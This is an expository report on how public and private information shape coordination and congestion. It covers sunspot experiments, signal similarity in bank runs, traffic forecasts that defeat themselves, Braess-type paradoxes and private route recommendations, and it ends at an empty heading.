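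Cheung and Friedman (2008) used a different design in *Speculative Attacks*, letting players attack at any moment. Attacks succeeded in 233 of 344 possible cases, and more often when players could see public information about the state or about how much others had already sold. Public information also helped attackers in the Frankfurt and Barcelona experiments.

The same result could mean that public information makes bank runs less likely. Attacking a currency is profitable only if enough speculators join in, whereas depositors and lenders who leave their money in place gain only if enough others do the same. Heinemann concludes that public information makes currency attacks more likely but makes lenders less likely to force a firm to close needlessly. However, the experiments did not test a bank run directly, and losing one's savings may feel different from missing a chance to earn more.

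### Sunspots

When there are two equilibria, people may choose between them based on something irrelevant. Suppose two depositors both know that θ is 0.4, and each expects the other to run if it rains on Monday morning and to stay if it doesn't. Each should then do what they expect the other to do, so whether the bank survives depends on the rain, even though rain has no effect on the bank's health.

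Economists call such a signal a *sunspot*, after William Jevons's nineteenth-century theory linking the business cycle to activity on the sun. The rain can coordinate the depositors only because it is public. A public sunspot is a simple case of correlated equilibrium, which the section on private recommendations explains. Sunspots cannot coordinate depositors if private signals leave only one equilibrium, as Heinemann and Illing showed in *Speculative attacks* (2002).

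Sunspots are hard to identify outside a laboratory because almost any public event might also carry real news, so Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017), in *The Power of Sunspots*, created them in the laboratory. They had 288 students in Berlin play in groups of six, with new random pairs in each of 80 rounds. Both players in a pair chose a number from 0 to 100, and each earned 200 points minus one-fiftieth of the squared distance between their numbers. Any number was equally good if both chose it, but 50 was the safest because a partner's number could not be more than 50 away.

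In most versions, players also saw a signal of either 0 or 100, which did not affect their payoffs. A computer picked one of these two numbers at random, and each signal had a 75 or 95 percent chance of matching it. The researchers counted a group as settled if at least four of its six members were using almost the same strategy by the end.

| Signals | Chance that the partner saw the same signal | Groups settled on 50 | Groups settled on following a signal | Average distance from 50 |
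|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6 of 6 | – | 0.8 |
| Private, 75 percent accurate | 62.5% | 6 of 6 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Private, 95 percent accurate | 90.5% | 3 of 6 | 2 | 17.3 |
| Public | 100% | 0 of 6 | 6 | 46.7 |
| One public and one private | 100% (public signal) | 1 of 12 | 7 | 31.6 |

All six groups with a public signal learned to choose 0 when the signal was 0 and 100 when it was 100. Earlier experimenters had produced sunspot equilibria by first training people to believe in the signal, but these players had no such training.

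The two groups that followed highly correlated private signals were not in equilibrium. If a player sees 100 and her partner simply follows his own signal, he chooses 100 with probability 90.5 percent and 0 otherwise. Her best reply is his average choice, 90.5. If he reasons the same way, her best reply falls to 82.8, and each further step multiplies the distance from 50 by 0.81. Both players keep wanting to change until they choose 50. Choices in the two groups stopped near 90 and 10, about one step from following the signal exactly.

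They had little to gain from reasoning further. If her partner follows his signal, a player expects 181 points from following her own and 183 from the best reply. With the less accurate private signals, the figures are 125 and 153, and all the groups learned to ignore those signals. Fehr and colleagues suggest that when signals are highly correlated, some people find that another step of reasoning isn't worth the effort. But a pair who follow their signals lose much more than 2 points together, since each would earn 200 if both chose 50.

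The researchers checked this result with a different kind of signal. The computer showed its number to each player with 90 percent probability and otherwise showed nothing. Again, choices do not depend on the number in any equilibrium, yet two of six groups settled on following it. In theory, a signal loses all its power to coordinate people if there is any doubt that others have seen it. In these experiments, that power declined gradually as the signals became less correlated.

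Private signals also weakened the effect of public ones. Players who had both a public and a private signal should have ignored the private one, but when the two conflicted, their choices were on average 9 points closer to 50. Partners' choices matched in 55 percent of cases, compared with 83 percent when players had only a public signal. Two groups compromised on 25 and 75, which neither signal suggested. When both signals were public, every group learned to choose the average of the two signals.

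All equilibria in this game paid the same, whereas in the bank example both depositors prefer the equilibrium in which they both stay. A sunspot may influence people less when one outcome is clearly better. Fehr and colleagues describe a bank-run experiment by Jasmina Arifovic and Janet Jiang in which sunspots affected behaviour only when people were very uncertain about what others would do. In an experiment by Julie Beugnot and colleagues, people ignored the sunspot when one equilibrium was more profitable and safer.

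### When more correlation makes a run harder

Information can also become more alike across people without becoming fully public, for instance when social media show similar people the same posts. Many observers blamed this for the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, whose depositors had read the same worrying messages on Twitter. Basak and colleagues found that the effect depends on how similarity is defined, and that correlation is the wrong measure.

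In their example, the bank's health θ is 3/2, 1/2 or −1/2, and each of two depositors privately sees a good, middling or bad signal about it. The signals are accurate enough that a depositor always stays after a good signal and always runs after a bad one. The size of the largest possible run therefore depends on whether depositors with middling signals can run in equilibrium.

The following numbers, which are not from the paper, show how more correlation can prevent this. Suppose the three states have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Both signals are good if θ is 3/2 and bad if θ is −1/2. If θ is 1/2, each depositor's signal is good with probability 0.4, middling with probability 0.2 and bad with probability 0.4. The table shows two ways the pairs of signals could arise in this last case.

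| Pair of signals when θ = 1/2 | Independent | More correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Both bad | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Both middling | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Both good | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| One bad, one middling | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One middling, one good | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| One bad, one good | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The correlation between the signals in this state rises from 0 to 0.2, mainly because opposite signals become rarer. A depositor with a middling signal knows that θ is 1/2. If she expects the other depositor to stay only after a good signal, staying pays her 1/2 minus the probability that the other's signal is middling or bad. This probability is 0.6 with independent signals, so staying pays −0.1 and she runs. With correlated signals it falls to 0.4, so staying pays 0.1 and she stays, which eliminates the equilibrium with the larger run.

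Higher correlation made opposite signals rarer overall, but it paired a depositor who had a middling signal more often with one who had good news, and no more often with one who also had a middling signal. Her decision depends on what she believes the other depositor has seen, given her own signal, and that belief can shift the opposite way from what a rise in overall correlation would suggest.

Basak and colleagues therefore define similarity by these beliefs. They call one arrangement of signals more similar than another if it meets three conditions:

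- each player is as likely as before to receive any given signal;
- whatever signal a player receives, she thinks it at least as likely as before that any other player received the same one;
- she thinks it no more likely than before that the other player received any particular different signal.

The more correlated arrangement in the table fails the last condition because a depositor with a middling signal thinks that a good signal is more likely than before.

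Greater similarity in this sense changes players' beliefs about each other but not about the state, whereas a new public signal usually changes both. Greater similarity also makes common p-belief easier to reach, because a player who is fairly confident of something becomes more confident that others are confident of it too.

### Opposite effects on coordination and congestion

Basak and colleagues prove that making players' signals more similar never removes a symmetric equilibrium of a coordination game and may add new ones. In a symmetric equilibrium, everyone follows the same rule for turning signals into choices. Suppose the rule is to run after certain signals and stay after the rest. When signals become more similar, a depositor who receives a signal to run expects more of the others to have received one too, so she has more reason to run. A depositor who receives a signal to stay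 expects fewer of the others to run, so she has more reason to stay. If the rule was an equilibrium before, it therefore remains one.

Conversely, if a change in signals never removes a symmetric equilibrium from any game of this class, it must have made the signals more similar. The proof covers two-action games in which the advantage of acting rises linearly with the number of others who act, and each player's signal is also her own payoff-relevant type. For bank runs and other games with a common state, a similar result holds under a weaker definition of similarity, which requires only that signals be closer together. That version covers rules with a single cutoff, such as staying whenever the signal is good enough.

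More similar information among depositors makes the largest possible run larger and the smallest possible run smaller, so a regulator can't tell whether it is dangerous without knowing which equilibrium depositors will play. A regulator who expects the worst equilibrium should want depositors' information to differ, while one who expects the best should want it to be similar. The theory shows how shared posts could have made a large run on Silicon Valley Bank possible, but it doesn't show that they caused the run.

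In congestion games, greater similarity between players' signals can only remove symmetric equilibria. Suppose each of the 50 drivers in the two-road game has a phone that names a road at random, and everyone follows their own phone. If the phones choose independently, this amounts to flipping coins, which is an equilibrium. Now suppose any two phones have a 60 percent chance of naming the same road. Each driver expects 29.4 others on the road her phone names, so following it takes her 68.6 minutes on average. The other road would take 53.0 minutes, so following the phones is no longer an equilibrium.

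Some situations combine both forces. People who want to overthrow a government need enough others to protest, but each would rather stay home if the protest will succeed anyway. In a companion paper, Basak and colleagues find that giving people more similar information increases participation when the government is hard enough to overthrow and reduces it when success is easy enough.

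## Why a shared traffic report can fail to relieve congestion

A shared traffic report can lengthen trips in two ways. Drivers may *overshoot*, meaning that so many switch to the less crowded road that it becomes the slower one. Or they may all judge the traffic correctly and still slow each other down, because none of them considers the delay they cause others. Drivers and forecasters can learn to avoid overshooting because it is a mistake, but drivers still ignore the delays they cause others even in equilibrium, when nobody is making a mistake.

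### Moving the jam from road to road

In the two-road game, 30 of 50 drivers took road A yesterday and 20 took B, and the average trip was 61.6 minutes. Suppose the radio broadcasts a tip every morning. Half the drivers who took the busier road the day before (rounded down) follow the tip and switch roads, and everyone else takes the same road again.

| Day | Road the tip names | Drivers on A | Drivers on B | Minutes on the named road | Minutes on the other road | Mean minutes |
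|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 15 | 35 | 76.0 | 44.0 | 66.4 |
| 2 | A | 32 | 18 | 71.2 | 48.8 | 63.1 |
| 3 | B | 16 | 34 | 74.4 | 45.6 | 65.2 |
| 4 | A | 33 | 17 | 72.8 | 47.2 | 64.1 |
| 5 | B | 17 | 33 | 72.8 | 47.2 | 64.1 |

From then on, the 33:17 split between the roads reverses every day. Each morning the tip correctly names the road that was faster the day before, but that road always turns out to be more than 20 minutes slower than the other one.

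The added delay depends on how many drivers react to the report. If a share s of drivers on the busier road switch each day, traffic settles into a pattern where the busier road carries a share 1/(2 − s) of all drivers. With one in ten switching, the mean travel time is only about 0.1 minutes longer than with an even split. With half switching it is 4.4 minutes longer, and with nine in ten it is 27 minutes longer.

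Moshe Ben-Akiva, André de Palma and Isam Kaysi discussed the problem in *Dynamic network models and driver information systems* (1991), before most drivers had access to live traffic data. In *Effects of Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Congestion Games* (2016), Liu, Amin and Schwartz write that the three distinguished *concentration*, where drivers with the same information crowd onto the same road, from *overreaction*, where drivers misjudge how others will respond and traffic can swing back and forth. The drivers in the table do both. According to Liu and colleagues, Ben-Akiva and others found in 1996 that traffic forecasts shortened trips modestly, while drivers who relied on current conditions could do worse than drivers with no information.

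De Palma, Arnott and Lindsey (1991) questioned the common assumption that route guidance reduces congestion. In their model of the morning rush hour, commuters choose a departure time and one of two routes, whose capacities vary unpredictably. Telling all commuters the exact capacities lowers the expected cost of travel, but inaccurate information can raise it.

Whether the swings die out depends partly on how drivers learn. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, models drivers as "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do. Suppose the share of drivers taking B always equals the share they expect on A. If they expect 60 percent on A, 40 percent go there. If they then fully correct their expectation to 40 percent, 60 percent go there the next day, and the swings never end. But if they correct by only three-quarters of each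 day's error, the share on A goes from 40 percent to 55, then 47.5, and approaches 50. Palacio-Vera finds the same contrast between full and partial correction.

Drivers need to know the size of their error to correct it this way, and a bare tip doesn't tell them. It is the same after a 26:24 split as after a 47:3 split. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, informing everyone was counterproductive at first, but people adjusted and information eventually made outcomes more efficient. (The section after next covers such experiments.)

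### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

The radio could forecast today's traffic instead of describing yesterday's, allowing for how drivers will react to the forecast. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasts could not do this successfully, because any forecast with enough authority would change the outcome. In *Reflexive Prediction*, a reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani describe the regress that had led people to this view. If a forecaster adjusts a forecast to allow for people's reaction, people react to the adjusted forecast too, which makes it wrong again, and so on without end.

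Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) showed that a correct public forecast can still exist, and Herbert Simon published a similar argument about election forecasts the same year. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives a simple version. Let q be the forecast share of drivers on road A, and let R(q) be the share who take A after hearing the forecast. The forecast comes true if R(q) = q.

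1. If the forecast is 0, the actual share cannot be lower than the forecast.
2. If the forecast is 1, the actual share cannot be higher than the forecast.
3. If R is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast never make the response jump, then somewhere between 0 and 1 the actual share must equal the forecast.

Suppose 90 percent of drivers would take A if the radio forecast that nobody would, and 40 percent if it forecast that everybody would, with the share falling linearly in between. If the forecast share is q, the share who take A is R(q) = 0.9 − 0.5q. A forecast of 80 percent puts 50 percent of drivers on A. A corrected forecast of 50 percent puts 65 percent there, and a forecast of 65 percent puts 57.5 percent there. But if the radio forecasts 60 percent, 60 percent take A. Repeated corrections converge on 60 percent because the share taking A changes by only half as much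 as the forecast. If it changed by more than the forecast, each correction would overshoot by more than the last, though a correct forecast would still exist.

A bare tip cannot come true if everyone follows it. The radio has only two possible messages, "A will be less crowded" and "B will be less crowded". The first sends all 50 drivers to A and the second sends them all to B, so both turn out false. Letting the radio announce a number doesn't solve the problem if all the drivers still react alike. They all take A if the forecast share on A is below one half and all take B if it is above, so the actual share on A jumps from 1 to 0 as the forecast passes one half. Only a forecast of exactly one half could come true, and only if the drivers, who would then be indifferent between the roads, happened to split evenly.

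The theorem also does not show how a forecaster would find the right number. Palacio-Vera objects that forecasters would have to know the whole response function, including how much people will believe them. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that at least one correct forecast exists in most cases where public forecasts defeat themselves. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in markets with uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

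*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) drops the continuity requirement by letting the forecaster randomise. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can learn, from observed reactions alone, to make forecasts that pass a chosen set of statistical tests to any desired accuracy, however abruptly people respond. But such forecasts may be useless to drivers. Suppose the radio tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to forecast 49.9 or 50.1 percent of drivers on A. If all 50 drivers react alike, they all take A after the lower forecast and B after the higher one. The forecasts and the actual shares both average 50 percent, so a test that barely distinguishes between the two forecasts shows almost no error, even though every driver spends 100 minutes on the road every day. Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass very demanding tests while explaining none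 of the variation in outcomes.

### When nobody misjudges the traffic

Suppose now that drivers always predict each other correctly. A share x of them take road A, where the travel time is 1 + θx², and the rest take road B, where it is θ(1 − x)². Road A has a travel time of 1 even when empty, perhaps because it is a longer route. The state θ is the same for both roads and might represent the weather. It is 1 on good days and 4 on bad days, which are equally likely.

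Drivers who don't know θ act on its average, 2.5. In equilibrium both roads have the same expected cost:

1 + 2.5x² = 2.5(1 − x)²

This gives x = 0.3 and an expected cost of 1.225.

If a public report reveals θ, drivers reach a different equilibrium on good and bad days. On good days they all take B, and everyone's travel time is 1. On bad days 37.5 percent take A, and everyone's travel time is 1.5625. The average is 1.281, so an accurate report that everyone understands increases average travel time by about 5 percent.

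The costs on each kind of day show where the loss comes from:

| | Good day (θ = 1) | Bad day (θ = 4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share on A without a report | 0.30 | 0.30 | |
| Mean cost without a report | 0.67 | 1.78 | 1.225 |
| Share on A with a report | 0 | 0.375 | |
| Mean cost with a report | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.281 |

The report helps on bad days by moving some traffic to A, but it does more harm on good days than it does good on bad ones. Without it, the cost on a good day is 1.09 for the 30 percent of drivers on A and 0.49 for the 70 percent on B. Once the drivers on A learn that conditions are good, they all move to B. This lowers their cost by 0.09 each, but raises the cost for each driver already on B from 0.49 to 1.

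No driver regrets this, because her travel time would still be 1 if she went back to A. But her return would help the others, because each driver on B delays the rest by a total of twice her own travel time. A planner who knew θ and could assign drivers to roads would send a third of them to A on good days, and the average travel time over both kinds of day would be 1.073. A planner who didn't know θ could get it down only to 1.092. The information could therefore reduce the average travel time, but drivers who consider only their own trips use it in a way that raises the average by more than the planner could lower it.

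A little algebra explains why the average rises. When drivers know θ, equilibrium puts a share (1 − 1/θ)/2 of them on road A, and each driver's cost is

(θ + 2 + 1/θ)/4

Without a report, the cost is the same expression with θ replaced by its average, so the report doesn't change the average of the first two terms. But the average of 1/θ is 0.625, whereas 1 divided by the average of θ is 0.4. A quarter of the difference is 0.056, which is the whole increase in average cost.

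### Conditions that turn the result around

Lindsey, Daniel and colleagues (2014) study two-route networks of this kind in *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions*. They find that information is more likely to do harm under four conditions, all of which hold in the example above: the routes have appreciably different travel times when empty, each extra driver adds more delay than the one before, shocks are of similar size on both routes, and conditions on the two routes are strongly and positively correlated.

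Relaxing these assumptions one at a time shows how much each matters. If A cost only 0.5 more than B when both were empty, the loss from the report would be a quarter as large. If they cost the same when empty, drivers would split evenly whatever they knew. If costs rose linearly with traffic, as 1 + θx on A and θ(1 − x) on B, the average cost would be 1.75 with or without a report.

For the other two conditions, suppose each road has its own θ, with the average still 2.5. The average cost without a report remains 1.225 in every case, but the cost with a report changes:

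| How conditions vary | Average cost with a public report |
|---|---|
| Both roads good or both bad | 1.281 |
| Only road B varies | 1.206 |
| The roads vary independently | 1.192 |
| One road good when the other is bad | 1.102 |

A report is most useful when it shows which road is worse. If bad weather slows both roads equally, drivers mainly learn from the report how strongly congestion will build up. On good days, this information encourages them to crowd onto the road that is quicker when empty.

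Accurate news about the total amount of traffic can also help. In an example from *Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand* (Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues, 2023), one road's cost equals the share of the population using it, and the other road always costs 5/6. Either everybody travels or only half do, with equal probability. Without a report, everyone who travels takes the first road, and the average cost is 0.625, counting people who stay at home as zero. If travellers learn from a public report that everybody is travelling, a sixth of them take the other road and everyone's cost falls from 1 to 5/6, which lowers the average across both cases to 0.542.

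Griesbach and colleagues study travellers who share one origin and one destination, with costs that rise linearly with traffic and uncertainty only about demand. They prove that revealing everything is always the best public signalling policy if and only if the network is *series-parallel*, meaning that one can build it by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. In their tests on real-world networks, full disclosure was usually best even though the networks were not series-parallel.

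### Learning that a road exists

A navigation app can also tell drivers about roads they didn't know. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) shows that this can slow those drivers down even when there is no uncertainty about travel times. In the original paradox, which Dietrich Braess published in 1968, building a new road can make everyone's trip longer. In the informational version, the road already exists, but one group of drivers learns of it and ends up with a slower trip than before.

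In one of their examples, with road names added here, a shortcut and an old street lead from a suburb to a junction. A bridge and a tunnel lead from the junction to the city, and a bypass avoids the junction. The first group of drivers, with 3.25 units of traffic, knows the old street, the bridge and the bypass. The second group, with 1 unit, knows the shortcut, the tunnel and the bypass. The first group then learns of the shortcut.

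| Road | Cost with traffic x | Traffic before | Traffic after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | x/2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Old street | x + 3/4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Bridge | 4x/3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Tunnel | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bypass | x | 2.5 | 2.75 |

Before the first group learns about the bridge, every driver's travel time is 2.5. Afterwards, part of that group takes the shortcut and the bridge. The extra traffic on the shortcut makes the second group, which doesn't know about the bridge, switch to the bypass. The tunnel, the only road that never gets congested, is now empty, and travel time rises to 2.75 for both groups, even though only the first received the news.

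Acemoglu and colleagues prove exactly which networks can make drivers' trips longer when those drivers learn of new roads. In a *linearly independent* network, every route includes at least one stretch of road that no other route uses. Two parallel roads are the simplest case. If a network consists of one or more such networks joined end to end, drivers who learn of new roads never have longer trips as a result, however travel times depend on traffic and whatever the other drivers know. On any other network with one origin and one destination, their trips can get longer, given certain relationships between traffic and travel time and certain initial knowledge among drivers.

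The guarantee covers only the group that receives the information. In the two-road game, suppose 40 drivers know only road A and the other 10 take B. If 15 of the 40 learn of B and move there, trips for all 40 fall from 84 minutes to 60, but trips for the original 10 on B rise from 36 minutes to 60.

Few real road networks belong to the safe class, and Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. The theorem establishes only that some combination of costs produces the paradox on networks outside that class, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The paradox is possible on fewer networks if the news leaves everyone fully informed. When all other drivers already know every road and one group learns the rest, that group can lose only on networks that are not series-parallel, the same networks on which the original paradox is possible. The example above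 is series-parallel, so the paradox occurs there only because the second group doesn't know about the bridge and the old street.

### The falling value of being informed

The lone driver who received a tip in the two-road game saved 14.4 minutes by switching. If others receive it one after another and switch too, the second saves 11.2 minutes and the fifth only 1.6. The tip's accuracy doesn't change, but each driver who follows it narrows the difference in travel time between the roads.

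Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2018), in *Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, found the same pattern when everyone anticipates everyone else. In their main example, a share f of drivers on the first road pay f each on normal days and 3f when there is an incident, which happens on a fifth of days. The rest pay 2(1 − f) on the second road. (Both roads also have a fixed cost of 20, left out here.) One group always knows whether there is an incident, and the other knows only the odds. Their formulas give these average costs:

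| Share informed | Informed drivers | Uninformed drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.635 | 0.824 |
| 13 percent | 0.704 | 0.798 |
| 27 percent or more | 0.773 | 0.773 |

Informed drivers lose their advantage once about 27 percent of drivers are informed. Up to that point, uninformed drivers gain too, because the informed ones leave the first road when it has an incident. Above that share, only some informed drivers change roads, and informing more people has no further effect on traffic.

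Wu and colleagues prove that on any network, the advantage of one information service over another never grows as drivers switch from the second to the first. Drivers with no information never do better than those with some, but a large enough group can do worse than a less well-informed one. In one example, a group whose service is right 80 percent of the time can have slower trips than a smaller group whose service is right 60 percent of the time, because the larger group's members all react to the same message. If drivers can choose their service, they keep switching until all services in use are equally good.

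The correlation between traffic services' messages matters as well as their accuracy. In one example, two services are each right 75 percent of the time. If they always send the same message, it makes no difference how many drivers use each one. If their errors are independent, drivers who use the less popular service can have quicker trips.

When drivers act in their own interest, more of them may get traffic information than is best for the group. Liu and colleagues model a choice between two roads, where the shorter road is the one prone to incidents, and find two thresholds for the share of drivers who are informed. Above the first, informing more drivers no longer lowers the average cost and may raise it. Above the second, which is equal to or higher than the first, informed drivers no longer have an advantage. Between the two, uninformed drivers still gain by getting the information,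 but the group can lose.

Adding a fixed cost of 1 to the second road in Wu and colleagues' example separates the share of informed drivers that minimizes the average cost from the share at which being informed stops being an advantage. The average cost falls from 1.235 when nobody is informed to 1.157 when a third of drivers are. Informed drivers still have lower costs than the others at that point, so more people would want the information. Their advantage disappears only at 40 percent, where the average cost has risen to 1.160, a tiny increase compared with the earlier fall. Hani Mahmassani and R. Jayakrishnan found a similar pattern in traffic simulations in 1991, where the total cost was lowest with only some drivers informed.

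A service could therefore inform only part of the public, or send different drivers different messages, as the next section explains.

### Drivers who settle for a good enough route

In all these equilibria, drivers take the fastest route, but many real drivers are content with one that is nearly as fast. *On Network Congestion Reduction Using Public Signals Under Boundedly Rational User Equilibria* (Massicot and Langbort, 2024) models drivers who accept any route within a fixed margin of the fastest. On parallel roads, this can raise the average travel time above its equilibrium level by at most that margin.

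On other networks, the loss can be several times larger. In one of their examples, drivers have two outer routes and a middle route that shares a stretch of road with each. In equilibrium, drivers split evenly between the outer routes and each trip costs 1. If they all take the middle route, that route costs 2 and the outer routes cost 1.5. A driver willing to accept an extra 0.5 has no reason to switch, even though every trip costs 1 more than in equilibrium. When several such networks are joined end to end, these losses can add up for drivers who cross all of them.

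A margin, meaning a difference in cost that drivers accept without switching roads, can also help. On good days in the weather example, the 30 percent of drivers on road A each face a cost of 1.09, while those on B face 0.49. If drivers accepted a difference of 0.6, they could stay on their roads after hearing the report, and the average cost would remain 0.67. But they might just as well all take B, which is also within the margin and would raise the average cost to 1.

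Massicot and Langbort therefore look for the public report that does best when drivers make the worst choices within their margin. If drivers will accept any route, the best policy is to reveal nothing. Otherwise, the best policy under a wider margin can be to reveal more or to reveal less, and in one of their examples the best amount both rises and falls as the margin grows.

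## Private recommendations compared with public announcements

A public signal can spread people out by giving them different roles. Drivers at a crossing all obey the same set of traffic lights, which keep them apart because green for one street means red for the other. A radio tip in the two-road game, however, causes crowding because it names the same road for all 50 drivers.

### What a traffic light does

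Suppose two drivers reach a crossing at the same moment. A driver who goes gets a payoff of 1 if the other waits and −9 if they crash, and a driver who waits gets 0. One driver going while the other waits is an equilibrium, but strangers have no way to agree on who goes. In the only equilibrium in which they behave alike, each goes with probability 1/10, which makes going worth the same as waiting (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0). They then both wait 81 percent of the time, crash 1 percent of the time and get an average payoff of 0.

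With a traffic light, each driver sees green half the time, while the other sees red. A driver who sees green expects the other to stop, and gains 1 by going. A driver who sees red expects the other to go, and would lose 9 by going too. Both therefore obey the light without police, and each gains 1/2 on average.

Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, called *correlated equilibrium*, in 1974. A chance device picks a recommendation for each player under a rule they all know, and nobody gains by disobeying if the others obey. Public sunspots, which can lead depositors to act alike, are another example.

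A radio station could do the same for the two-road game by asking drivers with odd number plates to take A and those with even ones to take B. If there are 25 of each, the drivers split evenly, and nobody gains by disobeying even though everyone hears the whole announcement.

### The obedience condition

Secrecy can help when the sender knows something about the state that the drivers don't. In *information design*, a sender tries to steer the outcome by choosing in advance a publicly known rule for who learns what in each state. Nachbar and Xu (2020), in *The Power of Signaling*, note that the sender's private messages can simply be recommended actions. If some message would lead a driver to take road A, the sender can replace it with "take A" and get the same result.

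The recommendations must satisfy the *obedience* condition: following one's own must be the best reply if everyone else follows theirs. Suppose there are so many drivers that none of them affects the traffic alone. Let P(θ) be the probability of state θ, sᵢ(θ) the share of drivers who get the message "take road i" in that state, and cᵢ(θ) the resulting travel time on road i. Drivers with that message have no reason to prefer road j if

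Σ P(θ) sᵢ(θ) [cᵢ(θ) − cⱼ(θ)] ≤ 0

where the sum runs over all states. The share sᵢ(θ) enters because the message is itself evidence. A driver who hears "take road i" is more likely to be in a state where many drivers hear it.

### Three roads

Nachbar and Xu use a three-road example to show how much private recommendations can achieve. In the simplest version, one road is safe and always costs 1. Of the other two, one is good and costs x, the share of drivers who use it, and the other is bad and costs 2. Each is equally likely to be the good one, and only the sender knows which it is.

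No public signal can lower the average cost below 1. Suppose that after a signal, everyone believes with probability λ, which is at least 1/2, that the first of the two uncertain roads is the good one. The second road then has an expected cost of at least 1, and more than 1 if anyone uses it, so nobody does. The first has an expected cost of λx + 2(1 − λ), and drivers join it until that cost reaches 1. If λ is 3/4, two-thirds of them take it. If λ is 1, they all do. Either way, everyone's expected cost is 1.

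Now suppose the sender privately tells a random half of the drivers which road is good and tells the others nothing. Both groups have reason to do what the sender wants:

- Informed drivers take the good road, which costs 1/2. The safe road would cost them 1 and the bad one 2.
- Uninformed drivers take the safe road, which costs 1. If one of them guessed between the other two, the expected cost would be half of 2 plus half of 1/2, or 1.25.

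The average cost is 0.75, and even a planner who could assign every driver to a road could not lower it. If a share x of drivers takes the good road and the rest take the safe one, the average cost is x² + 1 − x, which is lowest at x = 1/2.

This works only if the informed half don't share the information. An uninformed driver who learned which road was good could switch to it and lower their cost from 1 to 1/2. If everyone learned, they would all take the good road and its cost would rise to 1. Drivers' costs are unequal on any given day, but if the sender draws a new half each morning, every driver's cost averages 0.75 over time.

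Nachbar and Xu also prove a limit on what recommendations can achieve. The *price of anarchy* is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost a planner could reach. No signalling scheme can achieve a lower total cost than the planner in any state, so the average cost under full disclosure is at most the average cost under the best scheme multiplied by the highest price of anarchy in any state. In the three-road example, the ratio is 1/0.75, or 4/3, and private messages achieve the whole possible gain. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos showed in 2002 that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 when costs rise linearly with traffic and each driver is a tiny part of it. On such networks, private schemes can reduce the average cost under full disclosure by at most a quarter.

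### Hiding the roadworks from some drivers

The uninformed drivers in the three-road example learned nothing, but a sender can also give every driver a recommendation that reveals part of the truth. *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* (Das, Kamenica and Mirka, 2025; first presented in 2017) showed that suitably designed information can reduce congestion when road conditions are uncertain. In the model, drivers choose between a road that slows down with traffic and an alternative whose travel time depends on the uncertain conditions.

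The following numbers are this report's own and illustrate the method. Road A takes 20 minutes when clear and 60 when there are roadworks, however many drivers use it, and the two states are equally likely. Road B takes 30 + 30x minutes, where x is the share of drivers on it. Without information, a third of drivers take B, and trips on both roads average 40 minutes. If everyone learns the state, they all take A when it is clear, which takes 20 minutes, and B when A has roadworks, which takes 60. The average over the two states is again 40 minutes, and it would be the same under any other public signal.

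A planner would put everyone on A when it is clear and half of them on B during roadworks, for an average of 36.25 minutes. The sender can achieve this by recommending A to everyone on clear days, and B to a random half and A to the rest during roadworks. Drivers told to take B know there are roadworks, and they prefer 45 minutes on B to 60 on A. All drivers are told to take A on clear days but only half are during roadworks, so a driver who gets that message believes A is clear with probability 2/3. These drivers expect about 33.3 minutes on A and 35 on B, so they also obey.

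Unlike the number-plate announcement, these recommendations would stop working if every driver could see all of them. A driver told to take A who found out that others had been sent to B would know about the roadworks and want to take B too. Even with private messages, drivers told to take A expect to save less than two minutes by obeying.

### When recommendations can reach the planner's optimum

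Private recommendations do not always achieve the outcome a planner would choose. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2025) gives the exact condition under which they do for a class of networks. In these networks, all drivers share one origin and one destination, every route includes a stretch that no other route uses (linear independence), and travel times rise linearly with traffic. The state affects only how long each road takes when empty, and the planner's solution uses every route in every state.

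Consider two roads on which the travel time rises by 1 as the share of drivers goes from 0 to 1, and let D be the difference between their travel times when empty. The condition then becomes

E(D²) ≥ 2|E(D)|

If the roads are equally fast on average, E(D) is 0 and recommendations always work. If one road is usually faster, conditions have to vary enough for drivers to believe that a recommendation to take the other might be good for them.

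In an example from Ambrogio and colleagues, the travel time when empty is 2 on the first road and either 1.8 + z or 1.8 − z, with equal probability, on the second. The average travel time is 2.4 whether or not drivers know which value applies. A planner would send slightly more drivers to the first road than would choose it themselves, which lowers the average to 2.395 − z²/8. Drivers will follow such recommendations only if z is at least 0.6. Below that, drivers told to take the first road would expect a shorter trip on the second.

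In the weather example from the previous section, private recommendations cannot achieve the planner's solution. That solution makes road A take 0.67 longer than B on good and bad days alike, so no driver would follow a recommendation to take A. The best scheme that drivers would follow sends about 20 percent of them to A on good days and 35 percent on bad ones. A is then 0.39 slower than B on good days and 0.22 faster on bad ones. Drivers are told to take A just enough more often on bad days that, for a driver given that recommendation, the two roads have the same expected travel time. The average travel time is 1.175, compared with 1.225 when nobody has information, 1.281 with a public report and 1.073 under the planner. The public report is therefore worse than no information, while private recommendations are better but achieve only about a third of the planner's improvement.

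### When only some drivers take part

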